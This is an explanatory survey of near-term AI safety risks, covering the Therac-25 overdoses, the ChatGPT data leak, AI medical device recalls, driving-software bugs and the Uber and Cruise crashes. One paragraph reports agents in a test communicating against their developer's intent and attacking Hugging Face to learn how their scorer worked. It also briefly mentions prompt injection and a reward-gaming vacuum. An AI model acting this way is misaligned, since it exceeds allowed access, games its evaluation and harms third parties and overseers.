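# Near-term AI safety risks from software faults, cyberattacks, misleading interfaces and control handoffs

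## What the risks are and how an automated system is put together

Near-term AI safety is the study of harm that AI systems already in use, or close to it, can cause through fairly ordinary engineering weaknesses. These systems include cars that steer themselves, medical devices that set a dose or guide an instrument, and assistants that read a person's mail and act on it. They can hurt people when their software contains mistakes, someone attacks it, a display or a control misleads the user, or control passes between machine and person at a bad moment. The subject differs from the better-known worry about AI systems escaping human control altogether because none of these harms requires a highly intelligent machine.

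In October 2015, after a year in which several prominent people had warned that AI might threaten human survival, Dietterich and Horvitz urged computer scientists to focus on more immediate problems. Their paper, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, named five classes of risk.

The first risk is programming errors. Engineers carefully test and validate the software of autopilots and spacecraft, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the same for AI. They saw difficulty in guaranteeing the behaviour of a system built by machine learning and in keeping it behaving well in situations nobody foresaw. One remedy they suggested was a second process that monitors the AI system, compares its actions with what the designer intended, and intervenes or raises an alarm. The second risk is cyberattacks. AI software is as vulnerable to intrusion as any other software, and it also has targets specific to AI, such as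 the training data and the preferences and trade-offs that designers build in.

Dietterich and Horvitz called another class of risk the Sorcerer's Apprentice, after the tale of the enchanted broom that keeps fetching water. For example, a passenger tells a car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. They wanted systems that work out what people probably mean, and that stop to ask when this is unclear. Another class, "shared autonomy", covers work that passes quickly between person and machine. They pointed to airline accidents that followed misunderstandings as pilots took over from autopilots. A person who has not been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation and can make bad decisions. They regarded the remaining class, the effect of automation on jobs and wealth, as largely a matter for economic policy.

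Communications of the ACM, the magazine that carried the article, also made a short video in which Dietterich gave a shorter list of justified fears: software can have bugs, criminals can attack it, and the user interface and handoffs between a human driver and an AI driver can cause problems. His reason was that AI is software. He said that a surgical robot killing a patient is completely different from a phone assistant giving the wrong starting time for a film. The mistake in the robot's code may be no bigger, but the harm is greater because of what the output is connected to.

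The video differs from the article in one place, where it has the user interface instead of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The two risks overlap somewhat, because people give their orders through an interface. But a machine taking an order too literally is a different problem from a person misreading what the machine is doing, so it seems worth keeping both.

Dietterich and Horvitz discussed the loss of control over machine intelligence only briefly. They wanted research on it to continue, but judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They argued that runaway self-improvement would run counter to what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Other researchers took a different view even then. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that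 few people would confidently call the chance of AI surpassing humans at most cognitive tasks negligible, and that a modest research effort made sense for the same reason as home insurance.

Events in July 2026 make "far in the future" hard to defend. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and one of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence,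 called the incident "a major warning shot". The exact counts deserve some caution because the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, tools they said were often unreliable. The models were not superintelligent, they ran with reduced safeguards, and the activity died down within days. Dietterich and Horvitz had allowed for such a case, writing that an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources need not be particularly intelligent to pose risks.

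### Faults, failures, safety and security

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, although people use "bug", "error" and "failure" more or less interchangeably in everyday talk. A failure is an event, observable by a user from outside the system, in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, typically a defect in code, design or data.

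Suppose a car's map holds the wrong speed limit for one road. That is a fault, and it lies dormant until the car drives there. When the planning software loads the wrong number, there is an error. If slow traffic keeps the car below the true limit, nobody notices. On an empty road the car speeds, which is a failure. A clean record on the road therefore shows that few faults have become active in the conditions met so far, but it is weak evidence about the dormant ones.

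A system can also fail when every line of its code is correct. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Russell and colleagues make a similar point about proofs of programs, which have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the machine may misbehave because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a proof that a car is safe might assume that nothing on a motorway stands still, which is false when a lorry breaks down. For a wrong ψ, they borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can score well by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

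"Safety" and "security" are harder to separate because writers define them differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as the combination of confidentiality, integrity (no unauthorised alteration) and availability to authorised users. If a car crashes because a hacker disabled its brakes, the first pair of definitions makes this purely a security matter. Under the second, it is a breach of security that caused a failure of safety. The second description seems more useful because the crash does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.

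The same taxonomy explains why work on bugs and work on attacks belong together. An outside attack can do harm only by exploiting a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external fault cause damage. A programmer who removes the internal fault therefore also prevents attacks that depend on it, perhaps without knowing it.

### The parts, from the sensors to the update channel

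The parts of an automated system are easiest to see in a self-driving car. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the classical design as a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before.

An automated car first collects data from its sensors: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning and counters on the wheels. Software combines their readings with a map to work out where the car is. Rain, glare or a dirty lens can spoil the sensor data without anyone being at fault. An attacker can also interfere at this stage without breaking into any computer, by altering a road sign or sending a false signal. Engineers call such a sign or signal an adversarial input.

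The perception module turns sensor readings into objects, such as a cyclist and a parked van, each with a position and a speed. The prediction module then estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds. Both modules may use machine learning, in which case a fault can be in the training data, where reading the code won't reveal it.

*Physical AI* (2026) treats it as a design requirement that information passed between perception, planning and control include its uncertainty and how long it remains valid. Suppose perception places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, with a possible error of 6 metres. If the planning software receives only the 20-metre estimate, it has no basis for leaving a margin. Estimates also go out of date quickly. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers nearly 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a rough estimate of where things are now can be more useful than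 a precise estimate of where they were. Because these faults arise in what one module passes to another, a team that tests each module separately may well miss them.

The planning stage chooses a path and a speed, and the control stage converts them into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Programming errors enter at these stages too, as do badly specified goals like the one for the ride to the airport. An intruder who reaches these stages through a network can move the vehicle.

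Some newer cars remove most of these joins. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera image to steering command, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with a single neural network. Developers commonly train such a network to imitate competent human drivers, then refine it on rare and dangerous cases by rewarding outcomes such as wider safety margins. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this approach handles unusual situations better than rules do. They may be right, though they describe the operational evidence as early. However, an engineer looking for a fault no longer has separate modules to inspect and replace. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's own account of its design, describes an intermediate approach in which a large learned model has a perception component that still produces recognisable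 objects, and the system checks correctness and safety while the car is driving.

The display, warning sounds and controls connect the person in charge to all the parts described above. Even when the software works exactly as written, harm may follow because the user thinks the automation is doing something it is not (human-factors researchers call this mode confusion). In many cars, the same person must also resume driving when the system reaches its limits, and there is a separate research literature on how well people do this.

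A driverless car still relies on people elsewhere. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person at a distance supplies information or approves a manoeuvre while the vehicle drives itself, from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes in real time. In both cases a wireless network links the vehicle to a control centre, where software may modify the sensor data before the operator sees it on a screen. Remote operation therefore has the same kinds of weak points as the car itself. The link may drop or come under attack, the screen may mislead the operator, and there is another handoff, to someone who is not in the car.

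The last part is the channel through which the manufacturer sends new software after the sale. Over-the-air updates let a company repair a whole fleet without garage visits, but they can also introduce new faults. Avižienis and colleagues classify maintenance as a development process, subject to the same mistakes as the original development. Programmers call it a regression when a new version breaks something that used to work. An attacker who took over the channel could reach the fleet as easily as the manufacturer does.

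Medical devices and consumer assistants have most of the same parts under other names. An assistant's sensors are its microphone and the text it reads, and its actuators are the messages it sends or the purchases it makes. A stranger may have written the text, and an instruction hidden in it can redirect the assistant. This attack is called prompt injection.

### Who is driving: the SAE levels

How much the person has to do depends on the type of system. For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels. The table combines SAE's names for these levels with plainer wording from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and examples from a public chart by SAE International (2021).

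| Level | SAE's name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives and monitors; the system gives at most a warning or a momentary intervention | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person drives and monitors; the system steers or controls speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person drives and monitors; the system steers and controls speed | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
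| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives; the person must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives within set limits; nobody has to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives everywhere in all conditions | As Level 4, without the limits |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upwards, what SAE calls an automated driving system performs the whole driving task within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. SAE calls Level 1 "driver assistance", but NHTSA calls Level 2 "additional driver assistance", and from here on "driver assistance" means Level 2. According to NHTSA, even the highest level of automation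 available to consumers requires the driver's undivided attention.

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 0 on the next. The level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whether or not the person performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

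This matters most for the cars that Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++", a level SAE does not recognise. Once the driver has chosen a destination, such a car can drive itself there, but the driver must watch continuously and be ready to intervene at any instant. Under SAE's definitions it is Level 2, the same as a car that only keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead on a motorway.

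## Programming errors in medical devices and assistants

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. It contained no AI, but its software took an order from a person, set up the equipment and decided whether to go ahead, as the software around an AI system often does now. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files, and could trace three of the six overdoses to particular mistakes in the code.

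### The Therac-25

The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For electrons it used a fairly weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To make X-rays it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the rays and absorbed many of them. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which also had a third position with a mirror and a light for aiming. The beam was supposed to stay off in that position. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

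An older model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless everything was in place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. A single programmer had developed the software over several years from an earlier machine's code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out any programming errors that testing had missed. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and gave no justification for the number.

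On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. The slip was common because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, and saw the message "beam ready". She was experienced and did this in less than eight seconds.

Her speed mattered because the software ran several tasks at once that exchanged information through shared memory. One task had already read "X-ray" and begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. During that time it was supposed to keep checking whether the operator was editing the prescription. But the check worked only while a certain flag was set, and the program cleared the flag after the first step of the process instead of the last, so the task missed her correction. Another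 task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, no part of the software compared the two settings, so the machine was ready to fire an X-ray-strength beam through equipment meant for electrons.

The prescription was for 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back.

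The machine then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine's side listed this as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no other documentation explaining it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The console also showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, which looked like an underdose. The beam had probably overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. When the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, later recreated the fault, he also got a misleadingly low reading until he extended the range of his equipment.

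The console classed the stop as a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear with one key. Such pauses were routine on the Therac-25; a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator therefore pressed the key, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to look for help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died of complications five months later.

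AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. The centre resumed using it on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with the operator until they found that the fault depended on typing speed. He needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. An engineer who entered the data slowly and carefully would never have seen it. This is a good reason to be wary of treating long hours of testing as evidence of safety. AECL's quality assurance manager had told users that the company tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant hours of use.

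A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine prepared for treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if this variable was not zero. The variable was stored in one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator had put the turntable in the aiming position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into place for treatment, just when the variable was zero. The program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with only the mirror in its path. After two attempts the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL fixed the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

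The best evidence of how much the missing hardware mattered comes from the Therac-20, which shared some of its code with the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students' unusual ways of editing were triggering the same bug. It had killed two people in Texas, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because the older machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

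AECL's confidence in its repairs also did harm. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. A few months later, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The physicist there later wrote that the improvement AECL had claimed was the reason they did not suspect an overdose.

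After the second Yakima overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer accepted software repairs alone. One of its directors wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. AECL added a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, along with an independent sensor and a hardware interlock for the turntable. Leveson and Turner agreed with this approach, and thought the individual coding errors mattered less than a design with nothing else to protect patients from them.

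Leveson and Turner also warned that the case was unusual, because most computer-related accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements, not from mistakes in the code. The Therac-25 is therefore a good guide to how coding errors cause accidents, but not to how often they do. Engineers have not fully absorbed the lesson about independent hardware either. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

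### The race condition, and a leak from ChatGPT

The Tyler fault was a race condition, a fault in which several operations run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first. Such faults are hard to find because the program works whenever the operations finish in the order the programmer expected. In March 2023, a race condition caused ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, to show some users other people's information. The table compares the two sequences.

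| Step | Therac-25, Tyler, 1986 | ChatGPT, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator enters X-ray mode, and a task starts setting the magnets | The server requests user A's data over a connection that many requests share in turn |
| 2 | Within eight seconds she changes the mode to electrons | The server cancels the request before it has collected the reply |
| 3 | The task has stopped looking for edits, while another task moves the turntable | A's data stays behind in the connection, which goes back into use |
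| 4 | The beam comes on with settings that do not match the turntable | A request for user B uses the connection and receives A's data |

OpenAI traced the leak to open-source software called redis-py. ChatGPT's servers used it to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store, so they didn't have to query the main database for every request. The language model was not involved. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a surge in cancelled requests, which gave a rare fault many more chances to occur.

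Most of the time the misdirected data caused a server error, and the user had to try again. But when the leftover data was of the right type, the program accepted it. Some users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI also found that the fault might have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

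The 1.2% figure is the share of people whose details might have been visible. OpenAI believed the number whose details reached someone else was extremely low, since a subscriber had to open a misaddressed email or visit a particular account page during those hours. These figures come from the company's own investigation. OpenAI also said a few emails might have gone to the wrong people before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any.

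Besides testing a fix for the library, OpenAI added a check that cached data belongs to the user who asked for it. Like the turntable sensor on the repaired Therac-25, this check guards against the bad outcome whatever the cause. It is weaker in one respect, because it is software and can have faults of its own. The harm was much milder than in Texas, mainly because the cache supplied a web page. If it had supplied prescriptions to a machine like the Therac-25, the same mix-up could have given one patient another patient's dose.

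### How often manufacturers recall AI medical devices

The Therac-25 reached the US market through pre-market notification, a procedure in which a manufacturer argues that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States still take this route, now usually called 510(k) after a section of the law. The procedure does not require manufacturers to test the device on patients beforehand.

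In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 such devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. A recall is the formal procedure for correcting a defect, which for software may only require an update. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 "recall events" in total. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, and some devices had many. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or losses of function for 44.

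These categories describe the problems manufacturers reported, so they do not show how many of the recalls began with a coding error. A wrong measurement could equally come from poor training data or a worn sensor. The count also leaves out any faults that manufacturers quietly fixed through software updates they did not label as recalls.

Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This comparison concerns how early recalls come, not how often manufacturers recall AI devices. Part of the difference may reflect the age of the devices, since a product that went on sale in 2024 could only have had an early recall by November of that year. Allowing for the different lengths of time devices had been on the market, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within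 five.

They also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggested that the higher odds for publicly traded companies might reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. Large companies may also have more units in use and more staff to follow up complaints, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

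A second study makes the finding on validation look less certain. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard of recall (roughly, the rate at which recalls occur over time) 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or a slightly lower hazard. Their statistical method is designed to shrink weak associations, which may explain some of the gap between the two results. Both results point in the same direction, and there are good reasons to test a medical device on patients anyway. But this evidence does not show that testing would prevent a large share of recalls.

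### What adverse-event reports can establish

The FDA collects reports of device malfunctions and injuries, which Reuters examined in a February 2026 investigation, carried in full in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent added machine learning to the system in 2021. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to these later reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

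Two patients who each had a stroke after an artery was damaged have sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

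Integra has a point about the reports. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. The comparison also leaves out the number of operations, and a rise from eight reports to 100 would mean little if surgeons had used the system many times more often. But these weaknesses also mean that the reports cannot rule out the software as a cause. Settling the question would require the rate of injuries per operation with each version, and preferably the system's own records of where it placed the instruments.

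Other manufacturers' replies show how hard it is to tell a software fault from something else. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to user confusion or problems with the data display rather than the AI. That distinction helps engineers find the fault, but either problem could still keep a doctor from seeing an abnormal rhythm that the algorithm detected. Another report said that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said that the report indicated no safety issue.

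Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share doesn't measure how many failures had such a cause, because a nurse or surgeon who fills in a report usually cannot see the code. Even the manufacturer's engineers suggested an electrical fault after the first Tyler overdose. Many failures also never reach the FDA. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by congressional auditors in the 1980s that the agency knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The law now requires hospitals to report, so that percentage is out of date, but the number of reports still depends on who notices a problem and reports it.

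The FDA's own specialists can look for faults more directly. According to former employees, scientists in its imaging and software unit tried to "break" the AI models in devices under review by running them in varied clinical situations and checking whether their performance declined over time. The unit had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025 and lost about 15 of them to government cuts. A spokesperson for the health department said the agency still applies the same rigorous standards, while two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled.

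## Driving software in situations its designers did not provide for

The Chinese technology company Baidu and the Autoware Foundation publish the code of their automated driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, along with records of the bugs that developers have reported and repaired. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) used these records to find out what goes wrong in driving software and where.

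### Bugs in Apollo and Autoware

The two projects had 16,851 recorded code changes by July 2019. Garcia and colleagues searched the titles and tags of accepted changes for words such as "fix", "bug" and "fault". Two researchers separately read the code and discussion behind each result and settled any disagreements. The team identified 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, or 211 in Autoware after removing duplicates.

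The most common root cause, with 139 bugs, was an algorithm that did the wrong thing. Repairing one of these took 104 lines of code on average. Another 136 bugs came from wrong configuration, and most of those only stopped the software from building or installing. Missing or mistaken conditions, such as a check the programmer left out, caused 50. Only six involved concurrency, the type of fault that includes the Therac-25's race condition. Garcia and colleagues concluded that such faults are probably rare in driving software. The Therac-25 is some reason to doubt this, because developers may never repair a fault they can't reproduce.

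The planning software contained 135 of the bugs, compared with 83 in perception and 57 in the software that works out the car's own position. Planning had an even larger share of the bugs that directly affected driving, with 90 of 140. In one bug reported in Autoware, for example, steering became unstable at the end of the planned route. Garcia and colleagues pointed out that research on testing had concentrated on object detection, and argued for more research on testing planning software.

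The proportions depend on the system. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a similar study of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people fit to many makes of car. Of the 235 bugs in that study, 31% were in the connection to particular car models, the largest group, and 26% were in planning and control. These figures do not transfer easily to newer cars in which a single neural network handles most of the driving.

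Counts like these are also a poor guide to how dangerous the bugs were. Only five of the 499 reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, although many of the driving bugs could clearly have caused one. And the method will tend to miss cases that the designers did not provide for. If a program makes no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, it runs as written, so nobody files a bug. A developer who later adds the allowance may well call it a new feature, and a search for "fix" or "fault" won't find it.

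### Tempe, March 2018

Uber was testing an automated driving system with this omission when one of its cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

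The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 mph along a lit, dry road when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle began to walk across where there was no crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

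| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along that lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
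| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The predictions were so poor because they depended on how the software classified an object. The software combined the object's past positions with a "goal" for its type. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time, and her past positions would have shown this if the software had kept them.

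A correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a marked crossing. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian and could detect which way they were moving.

The car had plenty of room to stop. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, it covered about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. The NTSB put the actual distance at about 350 feet, or 107 metres. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or 9.0 metres per second squared. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), so the car needed about 21 metres.

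Uber's software braked more gently than this. It limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how fast deceleration could build up, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. Under these limits the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it could have started braking a little over two seconds before the impact and still stopped in time. But 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane, out of the car's path.

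When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, about 22 metres remained. Braking as hard as the road allowed might just have stopped the car, and would at least have slowed it greatly. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the software checked whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

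Uber said it added the delay because the system might brake violently for hazards that weren't there, which was a reasonable worry. In the 18 months or so before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Those figures don't show how many followed needless braking. But fear of false alarms is a weak reason not to brake hard once the software has spent a second checking and still predicts a collision.

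The Volvo also came from the factory with a collision-warning and automatic braking system that responded to pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

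That left the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone, which she had put near the bottom of the centre console, was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down in that direction. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its records contain no input from her at the time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

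The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Then it installed the tablet, gave both jobs to one person and used the change to run more cars. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Over the ten months to February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, which gave Uber evidence that the person its emergency plan depended on might not be watching.

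The software did not assume that people cross roads wherever they like, or that an object's past movements still matter when its classification changes. Uber needed no new research to learn the first. Its operator training included pedestrians who cross away from crossings, operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber only had to make what its operators knew a requirement for the software.

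After the crash Uber made both changes, removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but engineers wrote the new software knowing exactly what had happened, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle another situation they had not planned for.

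### San Francisco, October 2023

The software in Tempe failed before the impact, but a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, did its worst damage after one. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the software wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath the car. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

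Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here the car pulled over because its software had misinterpreted the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

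*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the problem back further, to the software's failure to recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. The software lost track of her after the impact. When the car began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the car had just run over what was presumably a person. One camera captured part of her legs, but the system did not detect that the car was dragging her.

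As with the discarded positions in Tempe, Cruise's software had data showing that something was there, then planned without using it. A person who disappears from view right beside a car is probably still very close to it, so the software needed to treat the space under and around the car as occupied until something showed that it was clear. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests the simple safeguard of waiting for confirmation from remote staff before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This would not have prevented the first impact, but it could have prevented the dragging without any improvement in the car's perception.

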